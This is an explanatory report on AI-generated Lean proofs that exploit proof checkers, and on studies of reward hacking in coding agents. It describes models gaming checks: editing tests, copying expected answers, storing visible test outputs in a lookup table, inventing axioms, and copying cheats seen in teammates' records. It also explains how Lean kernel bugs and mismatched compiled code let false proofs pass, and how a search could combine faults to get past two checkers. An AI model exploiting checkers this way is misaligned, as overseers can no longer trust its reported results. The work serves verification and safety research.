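That claim is true, and the tactic has a legitimate purpose. Ordinary `decide` works out an answer step by step from the logical definitions, which can be very slow. `native_decide` avoids the delay by running compiled code instead. To make compiled programs faster, Lean also lets a function have a separate compiled version, and it does not prove that the two agree. Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, gives a tiny example of what can go wrong:

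```
@[implemented_by false]
def tralse : Bool := true
```

`tralse` is true by its logical definition but false when compiled. An ordinary proof shows that it is true, `native_decide` shows that it is false, and every statement follows from the contradiction.

The file's author created this mismatch on purpose. In September 2026 Trail of Bits, a security company, published a mismatch that was already in Lean's own library, in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an enormously high position, far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition returns an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole string. The company's "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem applies the function to the words "a truly marvelous proof". It shows by ordinary evaluation that the result is empty and by `native_decide` that it is not.

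Lean's editor showed the blue tick marks that normally indicate a finished proof, but an extra entry in the list of axioms revealed the trick. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

The researchers found the fault while testing a new code-review tool with GPT-5.6. Their finding is evidence that such faults exist and that AI-assisted review can find them, but not that a prover would find them during training. A prover would have to call an obscure function with an extremely large argument, and a yes-or-no reward would not indicate that it was getting close.

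Banning `native_decide` outright would also reject some good work. The company Harmonic used it in its proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Niels Voss's history of Lean loopholes in the thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025). Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and found them acceptable, though a little alarming because the compiled code had reported internal errors.

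According to Axiom's *verify proof*, the documentation of a proof-checking service, Lean 4.28 and earlier used a few fixed axioms for the `native_decide` tactic, while version 4.29 and later create new ones for each theorem. A harness that rejects only the old names would miss the new ones. Accepting any name that fits the new pattern is also risky, since a hostile author can give a false axiom a matching name. It is safer to allow only the three standard axioms.

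### What each check catches

Each of the recommended checks arose at least partly because someone had bypassed the earlier ones. The list of axioms exposes a `sorry`, a false axiom such as `shortcut` and any use of `native_decide`, but it relies on Lean's own record of what a proof uses. In September 2023, according to Voss, Jannis Limperg used a metaprogram to create a proof of `False` that the list did not expose. A month later, Mario Carneiro found a way to hide `native_decide` from it.

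Limperg's example probably inspired the replay tool lean4checker, which catches theorems that a metaprogram has added without the proof kernel checking them. By default it rechecks only the chosen file and trusts its imports, but users can have it replay those too. It uses the same proof kernel as Lean, so it is not an independent check. The tool has come with Lean since version 4.28.0, according to *Deprecated*, a notice in Lean's package registry, Reservoir.

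Replay cannot detect that a theorem means something other than it appears to. Rute's *A better Lean checker* gives a two-line file that redefines addition as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The file compiles, passes lean4checker and shows no suspicious axioms, and printing the theorem still displays 1 + 0 = 0. LongCat's altered divisibility is the same trick.

SafeVerify, which PutnamBench's maintainer used to recheck the large DeepSeek model's proofs, prevents this by comparing the submission with a separate file containing the intended theorem. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* explains that the tool replays both files, then checks that the submission has a theorem with the same name and compiled statement. It also requires the definitions to match, apart from those the task-setter left open, and permits only the three standard axioms. These checks catch the LongCat tricks described above.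 For instance, a theorem hidden below `#exit` is absent from the compiled file, and one with an extra premise has a different compiled statement.

In January 2026, Hanson got past SafeVerify with a file whose metaprogram built a malformed number directly in memory. The proof kernel's fast arithmetic then accepted two contradictory statements about the number's size, and the file used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem with no suspicious axioms. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the result because they load compiled files, including the malformed number, straight into memory. SafeVerify's developer released a fix within six hours.

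Comparator, the official tool, needed no change to reject Hanson's proof, because it rebuilds each proof from exported text. In the export, the malformed number became an ordinary one, and the contradiction disappeared. Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, thought that other exploits of this kind were almost certainly possible, and that the only consistent defence was not to load compiled files. In his view, everyday Lean gives well-meaning users a fast route and relies on external tools to deal with hostile ones.

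| Problem | Axiom list | Replay (lean4checker) | SafeVerify | Comparator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `sorry` or a false axiom | Catches | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Theorem added without the proof kernel's approval | Can miss | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Altered meaning of the statement | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Malformed data in a compiled file | Misses | Misses | Missed Hanson's case, since fixed | Catches |
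| Statement that was wrong from the start | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues say comparator would not address the `apply?` fault. That seems mistaken for the DeepSeek case. According to Lean's documentation, comparator passes a submission only if the proof kernel has accepted each named theorem, and the DeepSeek theorems never reached the kernel. A soundness bug in the kernel can still let a false proof past comparator.

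The strictest checks may be too slow for training. Bailey argued that replaying everything suits a paper or a high-profile result, but not a training loop that has to check proofs constantly. GasStationManager, SafeVerify's developer, thought the replay was worth the extra time.

Developers can get much of the benefit by applying the strict check to a small sample. In LongCat's faulty run, 71 per cent of accepted proofs at step 100 were exploits, so a random sample of five would have included at least one exploit 99.8 per cent of the time. Rare exploits require much larger samples. If one accepted proof in a thousand is an exploit, a developer has to recheck about 700 for an even chance of finding one.

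### Faulty statements that pass every check

All of these tools take the theorem's statement as given. To find out how often that is a mistake, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in all. The tests produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings about places where Lean's conventions differ from ordinary mathematics. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. The tests report such an operation only if they cannot prove that the exceptional case never arises.

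For 398 of the findings, the tests also produced a machine-checkable proof of the fault. Half of these come from one benchmark, ProverBench, whose files contain 199 uses of `axiom` or `sorry`. A prover could cite these instead of proving anything, but a list of the axioms its proof uses would show this. The other 199 findings are a better measure of what the tools miss. In 79 of them, the tests found specific values that make a supposed theorem false.

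Neither total is an error rate, because the same fault can count several times across the 13 overlapping versions and many warnings are harmless. The tests also cannot detect when a well-formed statement fails to express the original problem.

One earlier CombiBench problem asked about the smallest period of a sequence, and its Lean version assumed that no smaller number, including 0, was a period. But 0 is a period of every sequence under Lean's definition, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion followed. A proof that uses this contradiction is valid and would pass comparator. Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved Paul Erdős's problem 124 in a similar way, because the Lean version was weaker than the question Erdős intended.

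Faulty statements can also lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. DeepSeek's small model solved none of the originals but three of the corrected versions, and Kimina-Prover-8B solved none of the originals but two of the corrected versions. The originals also serve as a small test for exploits, since any accepted proof of an unprovable statement must rely on an exploit. Neither model produced such a proof, even though DeepSeek's had exploited Lean elsewhere.

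Language models can help find mismatches between a problem and its Lean version, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the faults, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were correct. Wang and colleagues used other language models to check whether benchmark statements were faithful, and replaced the ones that failed with versions written by LongCat-Flash-Prover. If those models raised similar false alarms, some of the replaced statements were already faithful, and the prover's scores are not strictly comparable with those of models tested on the originals.

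## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and bugs in proof kernels

Even the strictest tools for checking Lean proofs depend on a proof kernel to reject false ones. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a researcher in formal verification, published a false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. It used no `sorry` and depended on no axioms. Lean's official kernel and a recent version of nanoda, the main external checker, both accepted it.

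The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In July 2026 the conjecture was among the best-known open problems in mathematics. Kumar's file did not settle it, because the file exploited a soundness bug to derive a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same method could have "proved" the conjecture true.

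According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` on 28 July and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Lean (2026) dates version 4.32.2, which contains the fix, to 28 July as well, and warns that an exploit of the bug could also get past comparator.

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected. Brossard used the bug to prove 0 = 1 with Lean's strictest checking switched on, and Lean's replay tool also accepted the proof. The advisory rates the bug a serious security problem because engineers can use Lean proofs to certify software. Someone could publish a Lean package containing a hostile metaprogram, and anyone who built it might then rely on false guarantees.

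### The argument that the proof kernel never checked

Lean users define a new type by listing the ways to build its members. A family tree, for example, might consist of a name and a list of smaller family trees. This definition is *nested*, because the new type appears inside another type, the list. To check it, the proof kernel creates a temporary version of the outer type specific to the new one, such as "list of family trees", and checks the two together.

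Some types take an argument that nothing inside them uses. For example, a type of labelled boxes might include the label in the type's name but not store it in the box. If a tree contains a labelled box of trees, the temporary version describes only what the box holds and omits the label. The official proof kernel checked only the temporary version, so it never checked the label, which could be nonsense.

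*Test "nested-unused-param"*, from Lean Kernel Arena, explains that the nonsense in the Collatz file was a malformed *projection*. A projection reads one field of a record, and this one was for one type of record but was applied to a value of an unrelated type. To see the danger, suppose one type of record stores a proof that 0 = 1 in its first field. Nobody can make such a record. But if Lean let someone treat an ordinary record, whose first field is the number 7, as a record of that type, 7 would count as a proof that 0 = 1.

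The file hid the mismatch with a hash collision. A *hash* is a short number that a program computes from an expression to compare it quickly with others. Different expressions occasionally have the same hash, and the file contained two constants chosen to produce such a collision.

Ordinary Lean source code cannot trigger the fault, because the front end checks the unused arguments itself. To trigger it, a metaprogram has to send the definition directly to the proof kernel. The postmortem describes the fault as a programming mistake that does not affect Lean's underlying theory.

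According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, the GitHub user arthur-adjedj pointed out that the first repair still allowed a related kind of definition. Nobody is known to have derived a contradiction from such a definition. In August, Lean (2026) released version 4.33.1, whose proof kernel rejects them.

### Why nanoda accepted the same file

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately, in Rust, and it did not have this bug because it checked the unused argument. However, the version that accepted Kumar's file had a different bug. It did not compare the type named in a projection with the type of the record being read. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and the fix came about a week before Gopinathan's report on Lean.

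Neither fault alone would have been enough to fool both programs:

| Content of the file | Official proof kernel | Older nanoda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malformed projection in an ordinary place | Rejects | Accepts |
| Some other malformed expression as the unused argument | Accepts | Rejects |
| Malformed projection as the unused argument | Accepts | Accepts |

The bug in the official proof kernel was easy to combine with others because the kernel ignored the expression in that one place. An attacker could put any expression there that the second checker wrongly accepted. Lean therefore advised users who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

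The checker lean4lean, which is written in Lean, had the same bug as the official proof kernel because its code for handling these definitions was ported from the official code. It therefore offered less protection than one might expect from a separate codebase.

### Who was aiming at the checkers

The file is very unlikely to be an accident. Its metaprogram had to bypass the front end, which would have rejected the definition. The matching hashes have no mathematical purpose, and the unchecked argument also held an expression that the older nanoda would accept. These pieces have no obvious use in a genuine proof, whereas `apply?` and `Cardinal.toNat` are ordinary parts of Lean that DeepSeek's small model could have found separately by chance.

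It is less clear whether the model or Kumar decided to attack the checkers. Neither Lean's release notes nor Brossard's advisory names the model or describes Kumar's instructions. If Kumar asked for a disproof and the model exploited bugs in the checkers because it could not find one, the model cheated. If Kumar asked for a way to fool Lean, the model did what it was told. Lean's developers credit Kumar with discovering the bug, but they might have done so in either case.

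According to the postmortem, Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the nanoda fault had just come to light, but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. This suggests that the model chose the malformed projection, since otherwise Kumar would presumably have known where the idea came from.

The model probably did not learn of the report in training, because nanoda's fix came only about four days before Kumar published the file. It could have read the report online while it worked, found the fault in nanoda's public code, or tried variants until both checkers accepted one. Trying variants would require access to both checkers' verdicts but no knowledge of the fault.

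Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two faults surfaced so close together because models strong enough to find them had become available. Another discovery that week supports this. Patrick Hulin found a different soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 on 22 July to fix it.

### Deliberate searches for soundness bugs

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz file, mentions that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean. AI has made it easier to look for them.

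In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of a contradiction. It found seven in Rocq, another proof assistant, and some in independent Lean checkers, but none in Lean's official proof kernel. However, Brossard's list of affected versions implies that the Collatz fault was already present in March, so the search missed at least one real bug.

Stronger evidence came between 22 July and 14 September that year, when Lean's developers fixed five faults that could lead to a proof of `False`. Lean (2026) credits Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with finding the last three, fixed in version 4.34.0, using the company's internal models.

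| Fixed in | What went wrong | Found by | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.32.1 | The proof kernel allowed stray variables in definitions with hidden values | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The exploit does not survive export |
| 4.32.2 | The proof kernel skipped unused arguments in nested types | Kumar, with an unnamed model | An older version did |
| 4.34.0 | The proof kernel gave different answers to the same question about equality | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | No |
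| 4.34.0 | The proof kernel treated an undecided type as data | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Yes |
| 4.34.0 | A memory counter overflowed | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | No |

Hulin's bug was the least serious. To exploit it, a hostile metaprogram had to run in the same process as the proof kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted. Comparator was safe because it checks only the exported proof.

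The other four faults matter to anyone who checks proofs from untrusted sources, but not to mathematicians who check only their own ordinary Lean files, because every exploit needs specially constructed input.

Lean attributes the three September discoveries to adversarial testing, but the text of the two-person bet on future false proofs in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* treats it as unclear whether OpenAI found all its reported bugs deliberately. This matters because a bug that a model exploited while trying to prove ordinary theorems would be much better evidence for the argument from optimization pressure than one it found when asked to look for bugs.

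### An equality test that contradicted itself

The first of OpenAI's three faults involved a shortcut. A proof kernel must constantly check whether two expressions are equal by computation, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Lean's test is reliable when it gives a positive result, but it misses some pairs that are equal. For example, it can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C.

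To save time, the official proof kernel recorded the equalities it had confirmed and grouped the expressions accordingly. Once A, B and C were in the same group, it could accept that A equals C without running the test. If it had not already compared A with B and B with C, it would have rejected that equality, so the result depended on which comparisons came earlier.

A second shortcut let an attacker control the answer. The proof kernel checked its groups only when the two expressions had the same hash. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes an exploit that pads its expressions so that their hashes match at one moment and differ at another.

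The exploit uses this to corrupt an induction rule. Lean generates such a rule for every type that a user defines by listing its constructors. For whole numbers, the user supplies a proof for 0 and a step that turns a proof for *n* into a proof for *n* + 1. The proof for *n* is the *induction hypothesis*. The proof kernel builds the rule in two passes, one for what the step must accept and another for how the rule calls it. The false proof then works as follows:

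1. The attacker defines a type with a constructor whose argument counts as a smaller member of the same type only if A equals C.
2. In the pass that determines what the step accepts, the hashes match and the proof kernel answers yes. The step therefore expects four arguments, including an induction hypothesis.
3. In the pass that determines how the rule calls the step, the hashes differ and the answer is no. The rule supplies only three arguments and leaves out the hypothesis.
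4. When Lean applies the rule, the next argument along takes the place of the missing hypothesis. As a result, something that Lean has accepted as a proposition turns into the type whose two members are `true` and `false`.
5. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. It now has a proposition with `true` and `false` as its "proofs", so the two must be equal, which is a contradiction.

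Rechecking the exported proof with the official proof kernel did not expose the error, because the kernel built the same broken rule again. Checkers that construct the rule in their own way mostly rejected the file, although two others, rpylean and nyaya, accepted it in one round of the arena's tests. Lean's developers replaced the groups with a record of the exact pairs already compared, so earlier comparisons can no longer change the result of a later one. The proof kernel now also checks the induction rules it generates.

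An OpenAI agent turned the original fault into two exploits. The other exploit in Lean Kernel Arena, *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, does not involve the induction rule. It makes the proof kernel inconsistently classify a type as a proposition or as ordinary data.

### A mistake that two checkers shared

OpenAI's second fault also centred on that distinction. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof, or two "equal" proofs could give different values. The proof kernel therefore checks whether a record is a proof before reading any of its fields.

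OpenAI's models found a way to make that calculation stop without an answer. The proof kernel treated the missing answer as a no and allowed the field to be read. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* shows that the trick also works without the faulty record of equalities, so fixing the first fault would not have prevented it.

Blocking the extraction would not have been enough either. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*, Selsam's models use the type's induction rule to reach a contradiction without reading the field. The repair stops both versions because the proof kernel now rejects the type if it can't determine what kind of type it is.

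Nanoda had also accepted a false proof based on this fault. Unlike the Collatz file, that proof did not have to combine separate bugs in the two programs.

The third fault was in the Lean *runtime*, the software that supports Lean programs as they run. It counted references to each object in memory with a 32-bit counter, which could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make Lean reuse memory that was still needed and turn the resulting corruption into a proof of `False`. Nanoda was safe because it does not use Lean's runtime, but a checker written in Lean lacks that protection, no matter how much its code differs from the official proof kernel.

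### How much a second proof kernel helps

In slides from June 2026, Lean (2026), the project Leonardo de Moura created, presented a small trusted proof kernel and a growing set of independent kernels as strengths. But multiple kernels catch a false proof only if at least one of them rejects it, and both the official kernel and the older nanoda accepted the Collatz file.

A second checker helps a great deal if its faults are independent of the first checker's. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 fools the official proof kernel and one in 10,000 fools nanoda. Only one in 100 million would then fool both. On the hard task described earlier, where one attempt in 100,000 produces a valid proof, requiring both checkers to accept would cut the share of exploits among accepted outputs from 91 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

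A mistake shared by both checkers removes much of that benefit. Of the four recent faults that affect untrusted proofs, one also let invalid proofs past the version of nanoda current at the time, with no separate bug needed. If a quarter of the exploits that pass the official proof kernel also pass nanoda, the rate for both is one in 40,000, and exploits make up 71 per cent of accepted outputs on the hard task. The quarter is only an illustration, because four faults are far too few to estimate the real proportion, especially since people found them by searching for bugs.

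A search aimed at both checkers can find a fault in each one separately and then combine them. If each fault takes 10,000 attempts on average to find, the search needs about 20,000 attempts, plus whatever it takes to combine the faults, instead of the 100 million needed to find both in the same attempt. Both programs are public, so a model can test them separately even if the harness reports only whether both accepted a proof.

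Combining exploits for two checkers in one file may be hard. It was unusually easy in the Collatz file because the official proof kernel ignored the place where the second exploit went. The faulty induction rule doesn't allow this, since nanoda builds its own rule and rejects the type. A second checker can therefore still make an attack much harder, though how much harder depends on the particular faults.

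Lean Kernel Arena shows more broadly how far checkers share their mistakes. After Breitner announced it in January 2026, James Hanson noted in the discussion that nanoda wrongly accepted one of the tests (Breitner, 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*). By late November, the arena had 97 invalid proofs and 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. Fifteen entries, including the official proof kernel and nanoda, rejected all 97.

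Several of the others made the same errors. Six entries, which appear to come from four projects, accepted the same invalid proof. One of the six, metalean-fast, was also still accepting the Collatz test four months after Gopinathan's report. A careful user who chose the best checkers could probably do better than these results suggest. But the results are weak evidence about undiscovered faults, because developers can repair their programs until they pass the published tests.

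Slow checking is becoming less of an obstacle to using several checkers. On the arena's standardized measure, the official proof kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Nanoda takes 16 minutes, and nano-lean, the fastest entry, takes just over one minute. Adding a second checker to a training loop once seemed too slow, but it may now take less processor time than the official kernel's own check.

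Brossard reports that after the Collatz case, de Moura predicted such incidents would "keep happening", because AIs "are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". The postmortem maintains that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date, since the exploit needed two distinct bugs. That was a fair reading of the Collatz case, but OpenAI's second fault weakened it six weeks later, when a single mistake was enough to get past both programs.

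Lean's developers have promised to invest in more independent checkers and more testing. Anyone running a proof search can also reserve one checker for finished proofs, so that the search can't adapt to its verdicts, although the model may still be able to read its code. This would help against exploits found by trial and error, but not against a mistake that all the checkers share.

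## How often exploits appear when runs are counted

Deliberate searches found most of Lean's recent soundness bugs. To estimate how often an ordinary search exploits its checker, researchers need to count both the exploits and the total number of outputs examined.

The exploit rate can vary more than tenfold depending on the denominator. Suppose a search makes 50 attempts at each of 100 tasks. The checker accepts 1,000 of the 5,000 attempts, including 100 exploits spread over 20 tasks. Exploits then make up 2 per cent of attempts and 10 per cent of accepted outputs, and they appear on 20 per cent of tasks. If the checker accepted at least one attempt on only 80 tasks, and an exploit had the top score on each of the 20 exploited tasks, exploits make up 25 per cent of the best results.

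The rate of exploits on GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real code libraries, depends heavily on which exploits are counted. To succeed, a model's changes must pass correctness tests and reach at least 95 per cent of the speedup that an expert achieved. In the GSO team's analysis, GPT-5 compared each submission with the expert's version several times, and the majority verdict classed about 30 per cent of attempts as reward hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18 per cent of attempts, and hacks that passed the tests and met the speed requirement made up 1 to 5 per cent.

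All three GSO figures are shares of attempts, so even the last does not measure the share of successes that were hacks. If a model solved 12 per cent of the tasks honestly and another 3 per cent by hacking, hacks would make up 20 per cent of its successes. When the developers discounted hacks, o3 fell from second to sixth place on their leaderboard.

The hacks GPT-5 flagged varied widely. One of o3's submissions made Python load another copy of the library, so the harness never timed the code that o3 was supposed to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sped up a test for whether row numbers were consecutive by checking only three of them. This usually works, but it accepts 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 as consecutive and then returns the wrong rows. The developers reviewed hundreds of flagged hacks by hand while tuning the judge, but did not report its error rate.

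### Clear and ambiguous programming problems

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agents could read and edit some of the tests, but the researchers hid others. The researchers used the hidden tests, other language models and a check for edited files to flag suspicious runs, which a person then reviewed.

| Agent | Reward hacks, 145 clear problems | Heuristic solutions, same problems | Reward hacks, 9 ambiguous problems |
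| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 (0.7%) | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44%) |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 3 (2.1%) | 30 (20.7%) | 3 (33%) |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 1 (0.7%) | 0 | 2 (22%) |

A *heuristic solution* makes some attempt at the problem without solving it in general. For example, one program solved small cases correctly and printed 0 for all large ones. Counting heuristic solutions as reward hacks would raise Claude Code's rate on the clear problems from 2 to 23 per cent.

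Three of the five reward hacks on clear problems gained the agent nothing. Two of Claude Code's three programs still failed the visible tests. Gemini removed the time limit from the test script, but its program also passed the original script. That leaves two runs out of 435, or 0.5 per cent, in which a reward hack passed the visible tests without solving the problem.

The agents cheated much more often on the ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some correct answers or contained errors. One problem asked for any pair of numbers that met a condition, but for one input the tests accepted only (20250126, 1), although any positive number could replace 20250126. An agent could hardly pass without copying the answer from the tests. The combined rate, 9 of 27 runs, fits the prediction that cheating takes over when honest success is rare, but some of the programs counted as cheating may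 have solved the stated problem and copied only the arbitrary answer.

However, models do not always cheat when they cannot pass honestly. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with those from ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks with deliberately wrong tests, where GPT-5 cheated in about 0 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 5 per cent. They suggest that models are more willing to copy an unexpected correct answer than a wrong one. Agents in ImpossibleBench were also told not to change the tests, which may explain part of the difference.

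### What happens with more search

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which Weco AI researchers presented at ICLR 2026, reports much higher rates under a broader definition. Agents spent 100 steps improving a public score, which the researchers then compared with a private score that the agents never saw. On 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score was the speed of a GPU kernel on its own, and the private score was the speed of training a whole neural network that used the kernel. On ten ALE-Bench optimization problems, such as scheduling and packing, the public score covered only some of the test cases.

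The researchers did 2,385 runs, using three models and five versions of the search, with three trials per task. The public score improved but the private score did not in 73.8 per cent of the KernelBench runs and 46.8 per cent of the ALE-Bench runs.

The paper counts every such run as reward hacking, but many may involve no exploit. If an operation takes 1 per cent of training time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5 per cent of the total, which random variation in the timings could hide. The GPU kernel would then count as a hack even though it was a real improvement. On ALE-Bench, the paper equates reward hacking with overfitting, which means tuning a program too closely to the public cases.

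On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public gain but no private one rose from 26.4 per cent at step 10 to 57.8 per cent at step 100. The researchers conclude that longer searches increasingly favour false gains. But the share could also rise because more tasks have a public gain later in the search. If 35 per cent of tasks had one at step 10 and 77 per cent at step 100, about three-quarters of the gains would be false at both points. The paper does not give the share of tasks with a public gain at either step, or explain why the figure at step 100 is lower than the overall 73.8 per cent.

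The researchers also had agents review their own search for signs of cheating. When agents did this after every improvement, the KernelBench rate fell from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent, but the ALE-Bench rate rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent. Results were no more consistent when reviews happened at random steps. With a 10, 15 or 20 per cent chance of review at each step, the KernelBench rates were 81.6, 61.5 and 79.9 per cent.

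The same team then tested agents on larger programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 systems, from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests covered features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. More search did not close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in the worst cases the gap often widened. Most of the failures the team inspected came from features that worked separately but not together, and deliberate exploits were rare.

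In one of the rare exploits, Codex, asked for a C compiler, wrote a real one that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search discarded the real compiler and kept the table because the table's visible score was higher.

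The best evidence for yes-or-no checkers still comes from Stroebl and colleagues, who found that false acceptances rose as they allowed more attempts. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradual for Code Llama. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, none of the four models benefited from more than five attempts per task.

### Training on an imperfect reward

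In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether training on weak tests teaches a model to exploit them. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short programming tasks for 400 steps. Some copies were rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the others for passing a separate set of about a hundred.

With the weak tests, 14.5 per cent of the rewarded programs failed the larger test set in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, a difference within random variation. The share also did not grow in two other small models or in a longer run of 800 steps. On unseen tasks, the models trained on weak tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind those trained on the larger set.

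The false acceptances came mostly from tasks with poor tests. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task and marked the tasks where the weak tests accepted programs that the larger set of tests rejected. During training, 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs on those tasks were false acceptances, compared with 2.1 per cent on the rest.

Even these figures include some correct programs, because the larger test set also had faults. A review of all 2,821 programs counted as false acceptances from the main model confirmed that 48 per cent were incorrect. A search for signs of deliberate hacking found none, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Correct and incorrect programs earned the same reward when the weak tests accepted both, so there was little reason for training to favour the incorrect ones.

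In other experiments, training made exploitation worse. Arunkumar V, Gandhudi and Gangadharan G. (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain access decisions and could calculate exactly which reasons justified each one. One faulty checker tested only whether the stated reasons were sufficient, so adding irrelevant ones did not lower a model's score. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 held-out examples. Zhao and colleagues also cite a benchmark by Thaman on which the exploit rate rose from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent after reinforcement learning.

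The kind of error seems to matter more than its frequency. Zhang cites one experiment in which random errors did little harm even at 15 per cent of verdicts, and another in which training could collapse when the checker consistently accepted the same kinds of wrong answer.

Hacking can also decline while agents are being selected by score. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote the code that ran them, and the researchers kept the versions that scored best. Later versions hacked less often on 38 combinations of a GPU kernel and a training setting, although the selection scores came from other kinds of task. The researchers could not tell which changes caused the decline.

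### Published proofs after an audit

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) rechecked 635 published miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. It found no use of `sorry` and no unexpected axioms. Eleven Kimina proofs used `native_decide`, which is not an exploit in itself.

DeepSeek withdrew its one known faulty miniF2F proof, probably before the audit. Forum members in Jiang's thread had found the proof in the validation half, which the audit covered. Withdrawing it would have left exactly 438 of the original 439 proofs, the same number that were audited. This match is the main evidence for the timing, because the *ProofGate* abstract doesn't mention the withdrawal.

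The zero-in-635 result therefore probably leaves out a known exploit. It also doesn't cover the rejected attempts or the small model's faulty PutnamBench proofs. Yang and colleagues could not audit a third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, because its published "proofs" were only problem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof.

An axiom check also misses specification gaps. Yang and colleagues used a measure of similarity in wording to estimate that 15.2 per cent of the DeepSeek test items had formal statements that did not match the original problems. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Thomas Zhu pointed out that DeepSeek's prover had exploited an incorrect formal statement of one miniF2F problem.

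*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested whether models create such mismatches themselves. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove the results, so they could have changed the premises to make the proofs easier. When the models did both steps together, the researchers found no systematic cheating, even with prompts that encouraged it, and the models usually reported failure instead. When the researchers separated the steps, GPT-5 invented axioms during the proof and DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises. The mistranslations were harder to detect because the resulting proofs were consistent with them.

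### When one agent sees another cheat

Most of these studies treat runs as separate, but many search loops show a model successful work from earlier attempts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured the effect of this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, so every correct program failed one faulty test. The agents had instructions not to bypass tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish.

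Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 per cent cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' previous submissions. Of those that saw a cheat the system had marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Besides the cheat, solitary agents and teams differed in their instructions. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Of 68 agents given an empty team record without the sentence, 4 cheated.

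A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, which gives a fairer estimate of their effect. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

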